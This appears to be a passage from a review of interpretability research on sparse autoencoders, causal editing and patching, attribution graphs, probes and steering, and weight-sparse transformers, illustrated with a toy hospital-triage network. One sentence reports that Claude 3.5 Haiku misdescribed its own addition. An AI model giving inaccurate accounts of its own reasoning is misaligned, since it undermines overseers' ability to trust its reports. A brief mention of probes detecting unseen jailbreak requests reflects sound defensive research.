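
Retraining the autoencoder from a different starting point gives another clue about whether a latent is a genuine feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents from a random GPT-2 could get high detection scores but did not reappear after retraining. An unnamed latent that does reappear is less likely to be an accident of one run, although it could still be an artefact that training reliably produces, like the "blistering rash" entry. A rare but genuine feature might also fail to reappear.

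If an unnamed latent passes these tests, an observer can refer to it by a number and a set of examples and use it to make predictions. A good name may come later, as it did for the cue that chick sexers had used for years without describing it.

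## Testing whether a feature caused the decision

A good label predicts when a latent will be active, but not whether that activity affects the network's decision. Suppose most patients with a cough also have low blood pressure. The triage network's cough latent would then predict admission quite well, even though coughs don't affect the network's decisions.

Researchers make three different claims about latents, and each needs its own evidence:

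| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The latent predicts the decision | Accurate predictions on new cases, compared with predictions from the original activations |
| Changing the latent changes the decision | An edit that alters only this latent, compared with edits of the same size elsewhere |
| The unaltered system used the latent | The same edit with values that occur naturally, plus tests of other paths from input to output |

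Lamsiyah and colleagues grade published evidence similarly. They point out that a latent can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of its role in the model's own computation is wrong.

### Changing one latent and nothing else

To test a latent, researchers change its coefficient, put the result back into the running system and watch the output. The obvious way is to decode the new coefficients and use the result in place of the original activation vector. But this also deletes the reconstruction error, and the system may have relied on something in it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

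new activation = old activation + dictionary × (new coefficients − old coefficients)

If the coefficients don't change, neither does the activation vector.

Suppose the network whose units A, B and C each hold the sum of two findings also has a unit D for cough. A plus B equals the triage score, in which low blood pressure counts double, and the network admits at a score of 2. A patient with fever, confusion and a cough has activations (1, 1, 2, 1) and a score of exactly 2. If an autoencoder has found the right directions but shrinks each of her coefficients from 1 to 0.9, its reconstruction is (0.9, 0.9, 1.8, 0.9).

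| Edit | Keeping the error | Dropping the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score 2.0, admit | Score 1.8, send home |
| Remove cough | Score 2.0, admit | Score 1.8, send home |
| Remove fever | Score 1.1, send home | Score 0.9, send home |

If the observer drops the error, the verdict is to send the patient home whatever the edit, so removing the cough latent and comparing the result with the original verdict makes the cough appear to have caused the admission. Keeping the error gives the right verdict in every row. It slightly understates the effect of fever, because a tenth of the fever is in the error, which the edit doesn't change.

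*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem differently, by comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. In the example, removing the cough then leaves the score at 1.8, and removing the fever halves it. This works only if the observer looks at the score, because the verdict is "send home" in both cases. Hoang and colleagues do measure scores, the ones a language model gives to possible next tokens.

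Neither method guarantees that the edited activations could occur naturally. An observer could set the fever coefficient to 10 and get a patient admitted for fever alone, even though no real fever would be enough by itself. The size of the edit therefore matters, and values copied from real inputs make better tests than arbitrary ones.

### An edit that opens a new path

In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input and replace some of its activations, either a whole layer or just one direction, with those from another input. If copying a direction makes the model answer as it would have for the other input, the direction seems to carry whatever distinguishes the two inputs, but this inference can be wrong.

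Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this inference can fail. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number from input to output through three hidden units:

- The ignored unit holds the input, but the output doesn't depend on it.
- The silent unit is always 0, although the output would change by twice its value.
- The working unit holds the input and passes it to the output.

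For an input of 1, the ignored, silent and working units hold (1, 0, 1), and the output is 1. We then replace the value along one direction, which mixes the ignored and silent units equally, with its value from a run on 5. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the working unit hasn't changed. The edit moved half of the ignored unit's difference between the two inputs into the silent unit, creating a path that the network never uses in an unedited run.

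Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, whom the model should name as Mary. They trained single directions to make the model act as if the names had appeared in the opposite order, and measured how far each one reduced the model's preference for the right name:

| What they copied | In one MLP layer | In the residual stream |
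|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8 percent | 124 percent |
| The learned direction | 47 percent | 141 percent |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 14 percent | 128 percent |

An effect above 100 percent means the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. Copying the entire MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, so it's suspicious that a single direction within the layer moved the model almost halfway to the wrong one. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output eliminated most of that effect. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, and further experiments supported its role in the task.

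In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions and see them instead as facts about how networks spread information across units. They also apply the check to the toy network's working unit. With that unit's ignored part removed, copying from the run on 5 raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the genuine path fails the check too.

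That failure depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than before. If one restores its length, the output reaches 5 for both the trimmed direction and the misleading one, because only one line in this tiny network's hidden space affects the output. Either way, the check can't identify the genuine path here. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the output weights of an MLP layer respond to 768 dimensions.

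The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so three shifts as large as the MLP direction's would change the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general warning sign. They compare the effect of every learned direction with the effect of copying in the whole activation vector at the same place, which involves no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part moves the output further than the whole does, the rest must move it in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained on movie reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing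 the entire review. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the replacement rather than to maximize its own effect.

This comparison reveals the MLP direction in GPT-2 but not the false path in the toy network, where the whole vector and the misleading direction both raise the output by exactly 4. An observer would have to test the ignored and silent units separately to detect the false path.

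### A used feature that seems not to matter

A patient with low blood pressure, fever and confusion meets both clauses of the triage rule. If the network has a latent for each clause, removing only one of them does not change the decision to admit her. Someone who removes latents one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both sends her home. With 100 active latents, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

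Removing one component of a language model may also change what the remaining components contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied factual questions in a model with 7 billion parameters, replacing the output of one attention layer with its output for unrelated prompts. In one example, replacing the output of layer 18 made layer 20 support the original answer more strongly. Some later MLP layers that normally push against the answer also pushed less. As a result, the damage to the answer was often smaller than the layer's direct contribution would suggest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour for single attention heads on the kind of text used in training, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

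*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation for "repair" than a component detecting a loss and taking over. Suppose a detector for low blood pressure adds 3 to the triage score, and a counterweight subtracts a third of whatever the detector adds, so the score is 2. Deleting the detector lowers the score by 2 instead of 3, because the counterweight's contribution rises from −1 to 0. The counterweight follows the same rule before and after the deletion, even though it appears to compensate for the loss.

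Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the strength of these neurons' signal and measured how later parts of the model responded. Of 81 directions in those later parts, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it. Lines fitted to the responses also predicted responses at intermediate strengths not used in the fitting.

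The 81 directions are not a typical sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones linked to words for truth or falsehood. But where the pattern holds, an observer can measure the counterweights and estimate how much deleting a component understates its contribution. This helps with proportional responses but not with the patient who met both clauses, since each clause was enough by itself.

The effect of removing a latent also varies with the input. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts, using three kinds of autoencoder, and recorded how the next-token scores changed. Few latents had one consistent effect. The effects were more orderly for latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, than for latents tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. This makes sense, because removing a latent used for copying affects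 whichever word the model was about to copy. Such a latent can affect thousands of decisions but have no single effect that could be added to its label.

### Joining features into an account of one decision

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues (2025), describes a way to find the latents behind a narrow task and the connections between them. One of its tasks is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The procedure has four steps:

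1. Run the model on pairs of sentences that need different verbs, such as one about a boy and one about several boys.
2. For each latent, multiply the difference in its coefficient by the slope of the output with respect to that coefficient. This estimates the effect of swapping the latent without running a separate test.
3. Keep the latents with large estimates, and estimate their effects on one another in the same way. Treat the reconstruction errors as extra nodes, so that the circuit shows where the dictionary missed something.
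4. Fix everything outside the circuit at its average value, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives.

About 100 nodes were enough for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half of it. The estimates in the second step can be wrong when a decision depends on a threshold. If a patient's triage score is well above 2, a small change has no effect on the verdict, so the slope is zero even for the finding that got her admitted. Researchers therefore have to confirm important connections with real edits.

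Each of Anthropic's attribution graphs explains one output for one prompt. It traces the computation through the cross-layer transcoders described earlier, keeping the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. Error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss.

Lindsey and colleagues, who used these graphs to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its own addition, also traced how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The main path to "Austin" was:

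1. The word "Dallas" activated latents for Dallas, which activated latents for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated latents for capitals, which activated latents that favour naming a capital.
3. The latents for Texas and for naming a capital together activated latents that favour saying "Austin".

The graph also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To test the main path, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas latents in the original model with that of California latents from another prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than finding a direction that merely changes the answer, because the researchers had identified the intermediate step from the graph in advance and the new values came from a real prompt. The test doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer.

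The method has limited coverage. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues reported in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), that a model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers matched the original's outputs in about half of cases. That test left out the error terms, which make the outputs match on the prompt under study without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are mostly successes. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. Researchers group related latents by hand to make a graph readable, and a different grouping could lead to a different explanation.

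### Comparisons with simpler methods

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained to detect a known property. If latents isolate the features that matter, a probe that reads a few latents should do well, especially when training examples are few. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification datasets. They also tried scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes that read latents did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

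Latents seemed to have an advantage when the probes trained on them could combine information from a whole text instead of only its last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this advantage shrank once probes on ordinary activations could combine tokens too. Other studies have found that latents beat ordinary activations at classification, but some compared latents only with activations from the last token.

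In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from a test of detecting harmful intent in chatbot requests, including kinds of jailbreak absent from the training examples. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could fit them, but it did worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. Dictionaries trained on chat data closed only about half of that gap. The team gave this line of research a lower priority, although Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

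These experiments test prediction, so they don't show what the model uses. But they undermine the practical case for training a dictionary when one already knows what to detect.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The simplest internal method subtracts the model's average activations in one language from those in another and adds the difference while the model writes. The SAE version does the same with average coefficients and then decodes the result. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their relevance, so a method scores low if its answers are in the right language but irrelevant.

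| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain activation differences | 84.5 |
| Neurons selective for one language | 80.1 |
| An instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Differences between SAE coefficients | 42.3 |

Plain differences scored higher than the SAE version in all 32 languages, with 97.6 against 85.4 in Chinese and 84.6 against 10.0 in Japanese. The high score for selected neurons also counts against the view that useful control requires a dictionary.

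*CLaS-Bench* suggests reconstruction error as one possible reason for the gap. But its SAE method adds the error back, so the model doesn't lose the information the dictionary missed. The error could still matter indirectly if the dictionary lacks directions that distinguish the languages. With the error restored, the SAE method adds a fixed vector to the activations, as the plain method does, so the comparison is between two ways of choosing a vector. It doesn't test whether individual latents are meaningful.

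The plain method also had more settings to choose from. It could use any layer, while ready-made autoencoders existed for only five layers of this model and for none of the benchmark's other model. The same strength can also produce different edits, because the dictionary can lengthen or shorten the vector when it decodes the coefficients. The best strength for the SAE version is uncertain, since the text of *CLaS-Bench* gives 15 and Lamsiyah and colleagues report 5. The result is a good reason to try plain differences first, but it doesn't establish that the dictionary lacks language features. *CLaS-Bench* cites earlier work that changed the output language with up to 90 percent success by adjusting one latent.

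### Features nobody was looking for

In all these comparisons, the observer knows the target in advance. But a dictionary may contain a latent for cough even if nobody has thought of coughs. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and others, argues for using dictionaries this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly would start with a probe or a plain activation difference for a known target, and they find dictionaries more compelling when one vocabulary of latents can serve many questions.

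This is a reasonable division of labour, and it addresses much of the criticism from probing and steering, but explaining a decision involves both jobs. Even when a dictionary gives reason to think that a network uses coughs, an observer still has to test whether it does. A suggestive label can mislead. In work that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers had linked certain latents to reasoning, and later tests added cue phrases or reworded texts without changing their meaning. A latent that responds to the cue phrases may represent no step of the reasoning but still make a model more likely to write its reasoning out.

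Results from 2026 also show how much a causal test can depend on the prompt's wording. Lamsiyah and colleagues analyse a study in which strengthening a circuit for judging sentiment in Gemma-2-2B raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt template and from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. The second gain may be smaller because the score started higher, or because the model used the circuit differently. The study didn't distinguish between these explanations.

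## Networks trained to be sparse

Instead of decoding a finished network, developers can try to train one that needs less decoding. They can make its activations sparse, so that few units are active for any one input, or its weights, so that few connections differ from zero. Its decisions can also be sparse, meaning that each rests on few features of the input. A network can have any one of these properties without the other two:

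| What is sparse | Rule for admission | Units active | Nonzero connections from the findings | Findings that guarantee an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Three or more findings | 1 of 32 | 160 of 160 | 3 |
| Weights | Three or more findings | Half of 5, on average | 5 of 25 | 3 |
| Decisions | The triage rule | All 5, if there is any finding | 25 of 25 | 1 or 2 |

The network with sparse activations has a unit for each kind of patient, and each unit needs all five findings as input to detect it. The network with sparse weights has a unit for each finding. In the network with sparse decisions, every unit adds up all five findings and counts a different one twice, but a weighted sum of the units still gives the triage score. Decision sparsity is a property of the triage rule, so every network that computes the rule has it, whatever its internal structure.

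### Early attempts

Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, compared two networks trained on 1,000 charts, each with 128 dictionary entries. One used sparse coding, in which units compete as described earlier, and the other was a plain autoencoder, which computes each response independently. For one patch of a chart, the sparse network used 5 entries and the autoencoder used all 128. The autoencoder's filters for a red line and a blue line responded almost identically, while the sparse network's entries were active only where the chart matched them. But sparse coding sets most coefficients to zero by design, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether people understood the sparse network's entries any better.

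*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* included tests with human participants. Its method refits only the last layer of a trained network, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For a classifier of everyday photographs, this left roughly 20 to 30 features per class out of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 percent. On a smaller dataset with ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell from 83.3 to 77.4 percent.

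In the guessing test mentioned at the start, people who saw five features were right 63 percent of the time with the sparse layer but only 36 percent with the dense one. Picking one of the three images at random would be right 33 percent of the time. Part of the gap between the two layers is probably because people saw more of the sparse layer's decision, since five features are a much larger share of the 20 or 30 behind a sparse prediction than of the 2,048 behind a dense one.

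The shorter list also exposed a fault in a classifier of abusive comments, which developers had retrained so that it would not treat words for religions or nationalities as signs of abuse. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* reports that, with a sparse last layer, the retrained classifier used such words as strong evidence against abuse. Adding "christianity" to some abusive comments near the threshold changed their classification. But the method does not make the layers that compute the features easier to understand.

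### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformer language models on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They kept all the weights at first, then steadily reduced the share, usually over the first half of training but over the first 80 percent for the largest, sparsest models. The sparsest models ended with about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

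Under this limit, spreading a feature over many units leaves fewer nonzero weights for other features. The code that packs five triage findings into two units needs nine nonzero weights, because four of the findings use both units. A code with one unit per finding needs only five. Gao and colleagues could add units without adding nonzero weights, so their models could have enough units for the second kind of code.

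They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark:

1. Give every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. Hold each node that is off at its average activation over ordinary training text.
3. Adjust the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible.
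4. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted ordinary text equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an observer could follow all of them.

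Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and correctly predicting an unexpected mistake is much better evidence for an explanation than a plausible diagram. Long lists also caused the mistake in dense models of similar ability.

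Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand and spent about a day on each. These are favourable cases, because they chose circuits that looked simple. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

### The cost of building for readability

According to Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap between sparse and dense models, but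 Gao and colleagues do not expect it to close.

At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

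OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests reducing the compute needed to obtain sparse circuits by training sparse models more efficiently or by extracting the circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues took a first step towards extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they edited the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type and translated the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

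*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. The method used less than 1 percent of the data that the rival trained methods needed for an equally good replacement, and its circuits typically had fewer connections. The paper replaces all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, with some further training, but only one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model. Because the circuits describe a replacement that only approximates the original, the method has the same weakness as a dictionary with reconstruction error.

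### Does sparseness make units easier to read?

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, varied the sparseness of activations directly. They trained 35 small language models on children's stories, with different numbers of neurons in each MLP layer and different limits on how many could be active at once. They then ran detection tests, like those described earlier for latents, on labels for 100 neurons in each of several models:

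| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal prediction loss | 1,024 | None | 60.5 percent |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | None | 66.7 percent |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6 percent |

In a test where guessing would be right half the time, the sparse model was much easier to label than a dense one that predicted text equally well. This is the most direct evidence so far against the thesis that sparse codes are opaque. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons, so the result doesn't extend to compact codes. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 generally requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

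The sparse model's circuits were small too. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer could reproduce at least 95 percent of the probability the model gave to its answer, and the median was 12 neurons.

Researchers can also use such a model to test dictionary methods, because its neurons are a known answer to compare against. Korznikov and colleagues gave a sparse autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct limit on active ones. The average cosine between a neuron's output direction and its closest match in the dictionary was only 0.47, compared with 0.71 for a transcoder.

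In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether even single weights have roles that can be described. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. The rule also had to work reliably on new text.

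By this standard, 15.0 percent of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a good description, as did 9.6 percent in a second sparse model. Only 1.5 percent did in a dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M. Roughly a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. The sparse models' advantage is large, but most of their nonzero weights still had no short description that passed.

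### Whether the tangle moves elsewhere

Limiting complexity in one part of a network may push it into another. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried an activation function that reduced most activations without making them exactly zero. They warned that low activations can hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them, a warning Korznikov and colleagues repeat. For example, a unit in a triage network might have an activation of 1 for fever and 0.05 for rash. It looks like a fever unit, but a later connection with a strength of 20 would restore the rash signal to full strength. Setting small activations to exactly zero prevents this.

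Limiting the number of connections does not prevent every way of packing several concepts into one unit either. If fever raises a unit's activation and rash lowers it, the two findings need two connections, as many as if each had its own unit. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their more complex circuits were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that wider models would remove it.

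Korznikov and colleagues' results support the explanation based on width. When they trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Both layers represented the same features, so the mixing came from fitting them into a different code.

Some information also ends up in how strongly a unit is active. In the bracket circuit, the strength of a single channel distinguishes no list, a list, and a list within a list, so knowing only that the channel is active isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Gao and colleagues deliberately put other information outside the sparse weights, in a separate dense table of about 4.2 million entries that records which token tends to follow which. The table's role is easy to state, but a description of the sparse circuits alone would leave it out.

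Researchers' simplifications can also hide structure. For the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues removed a layer that seemed to repeat an earlier signal, then strengthened the earlier signal to compensate. They acknowledge that such rescaling can conceal superposition. As a check, they replaced the later signal with a scaled copy of the earlier one. This did less than a fifth as much damage as removing the later signal, which suggests that the later signal was mostly redundant.

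Pruning may be a larger problem. In the 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. The model had to output "is" after a phrase with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 percent accurate, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this task. Pruning can therefore assemble a new mechanism from parts that do something else in the complete model.

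In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, so choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name worked equally well. Many of the resulting circuits used that shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The unpruned model was right on 81 percent of those same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the shortcut.

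Drori set unused nodes to zero instead of their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. This problem comes from the pruning rather than the sparse training, but it still weakens the comparison that found circuits 16 times smaller, because the smallest circuit that can do a task may not be the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, which gives the supposedly irrelevant nodes values from other inputs. A comment on Drori's post proposes removing subsets of the unused nodes, chosen at random or to be difficult, so that the errors from removing them cannot cancel out.

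### Short explanations without a sparse network

If the observer only wants to know which inputs mattered, sparse training may be unnecessary. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* defines the sparse explanation value (SEV) by comparing a case with a reference, such as a typical person who got the opposite verdict. SEV⁺ is the fewest values one must copy from the case into the reference to get the case's verdict. SEV⁻ is the fewest values one must copy from the reference into the case to reverse the case's verdict.

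In the paper's loan example, the applicant rents, wants over $10,000 and has a high school education. The reference has a mortgage, wants $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. Copying the applicant's loan amount into the reference is enough to make it high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Making the applicant low risk takes two changes, such as housing and loan amount, so SEV⁻ is 2. For the triage rule, with a reference patient who has no findings, the values are:

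| Patient | SEV⁺ | SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure and rash | 1 | 1 |
| Fever and confusion | 2 | 1 |
| Low blood pressure, fever and confusion | 1 | 2 |

These explanations are faithful to the system's behaviour because the calculation runs the system itself on each altered case. The paper reports low values for most common types of model, even when they were not trained to have them. It also describes how to train models for lower values without losing accuracy.

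However, the result depends on the reference. If the reference patient has a fever, SEV⁺ for the patient with fever and confusion falls from 2 to 1, and the explanation becomes "confusion" alone. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old who is told that a 15-year credit history would have got the loan approved. This could be true of the model, but the applicant would have needed credit from the age of six, which hardly anyone has. The paper proposes using several references, each typical of a different group, and choosing one close to the case. Closer references make explanations more realistic but tend to require more changes.

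A low SEV can also make a rule seem simpler than it is. Suppose a hospital checks for five findings and admits patients who have an odd number of them. Compared with a patient who has none, every admitted patient has an SEV⁺ and an SEV⁻ of 1. Yet the decision can't be determined without knowing all five findings, because changing any one of them reverses it. SEV is also best suited to tabular data in which each input has a clear meaning, which single words in a long text often lack.

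SEV is the same for any two networks that make the same decisions, so it can't show how either one reached them. Observers need to see the internal steps, which may be fairly sparse in ordinary models too. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made from MLP neurons are as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder latents. This conflicts with earlier work by Marks, Rager and colleagues, where neuron circuits needed many times more nodes than latent circuits. If the newer result holds up, observers could trace some decisions through ordinary models without weight-sparse training, provided they can also work out what the neurons mean.
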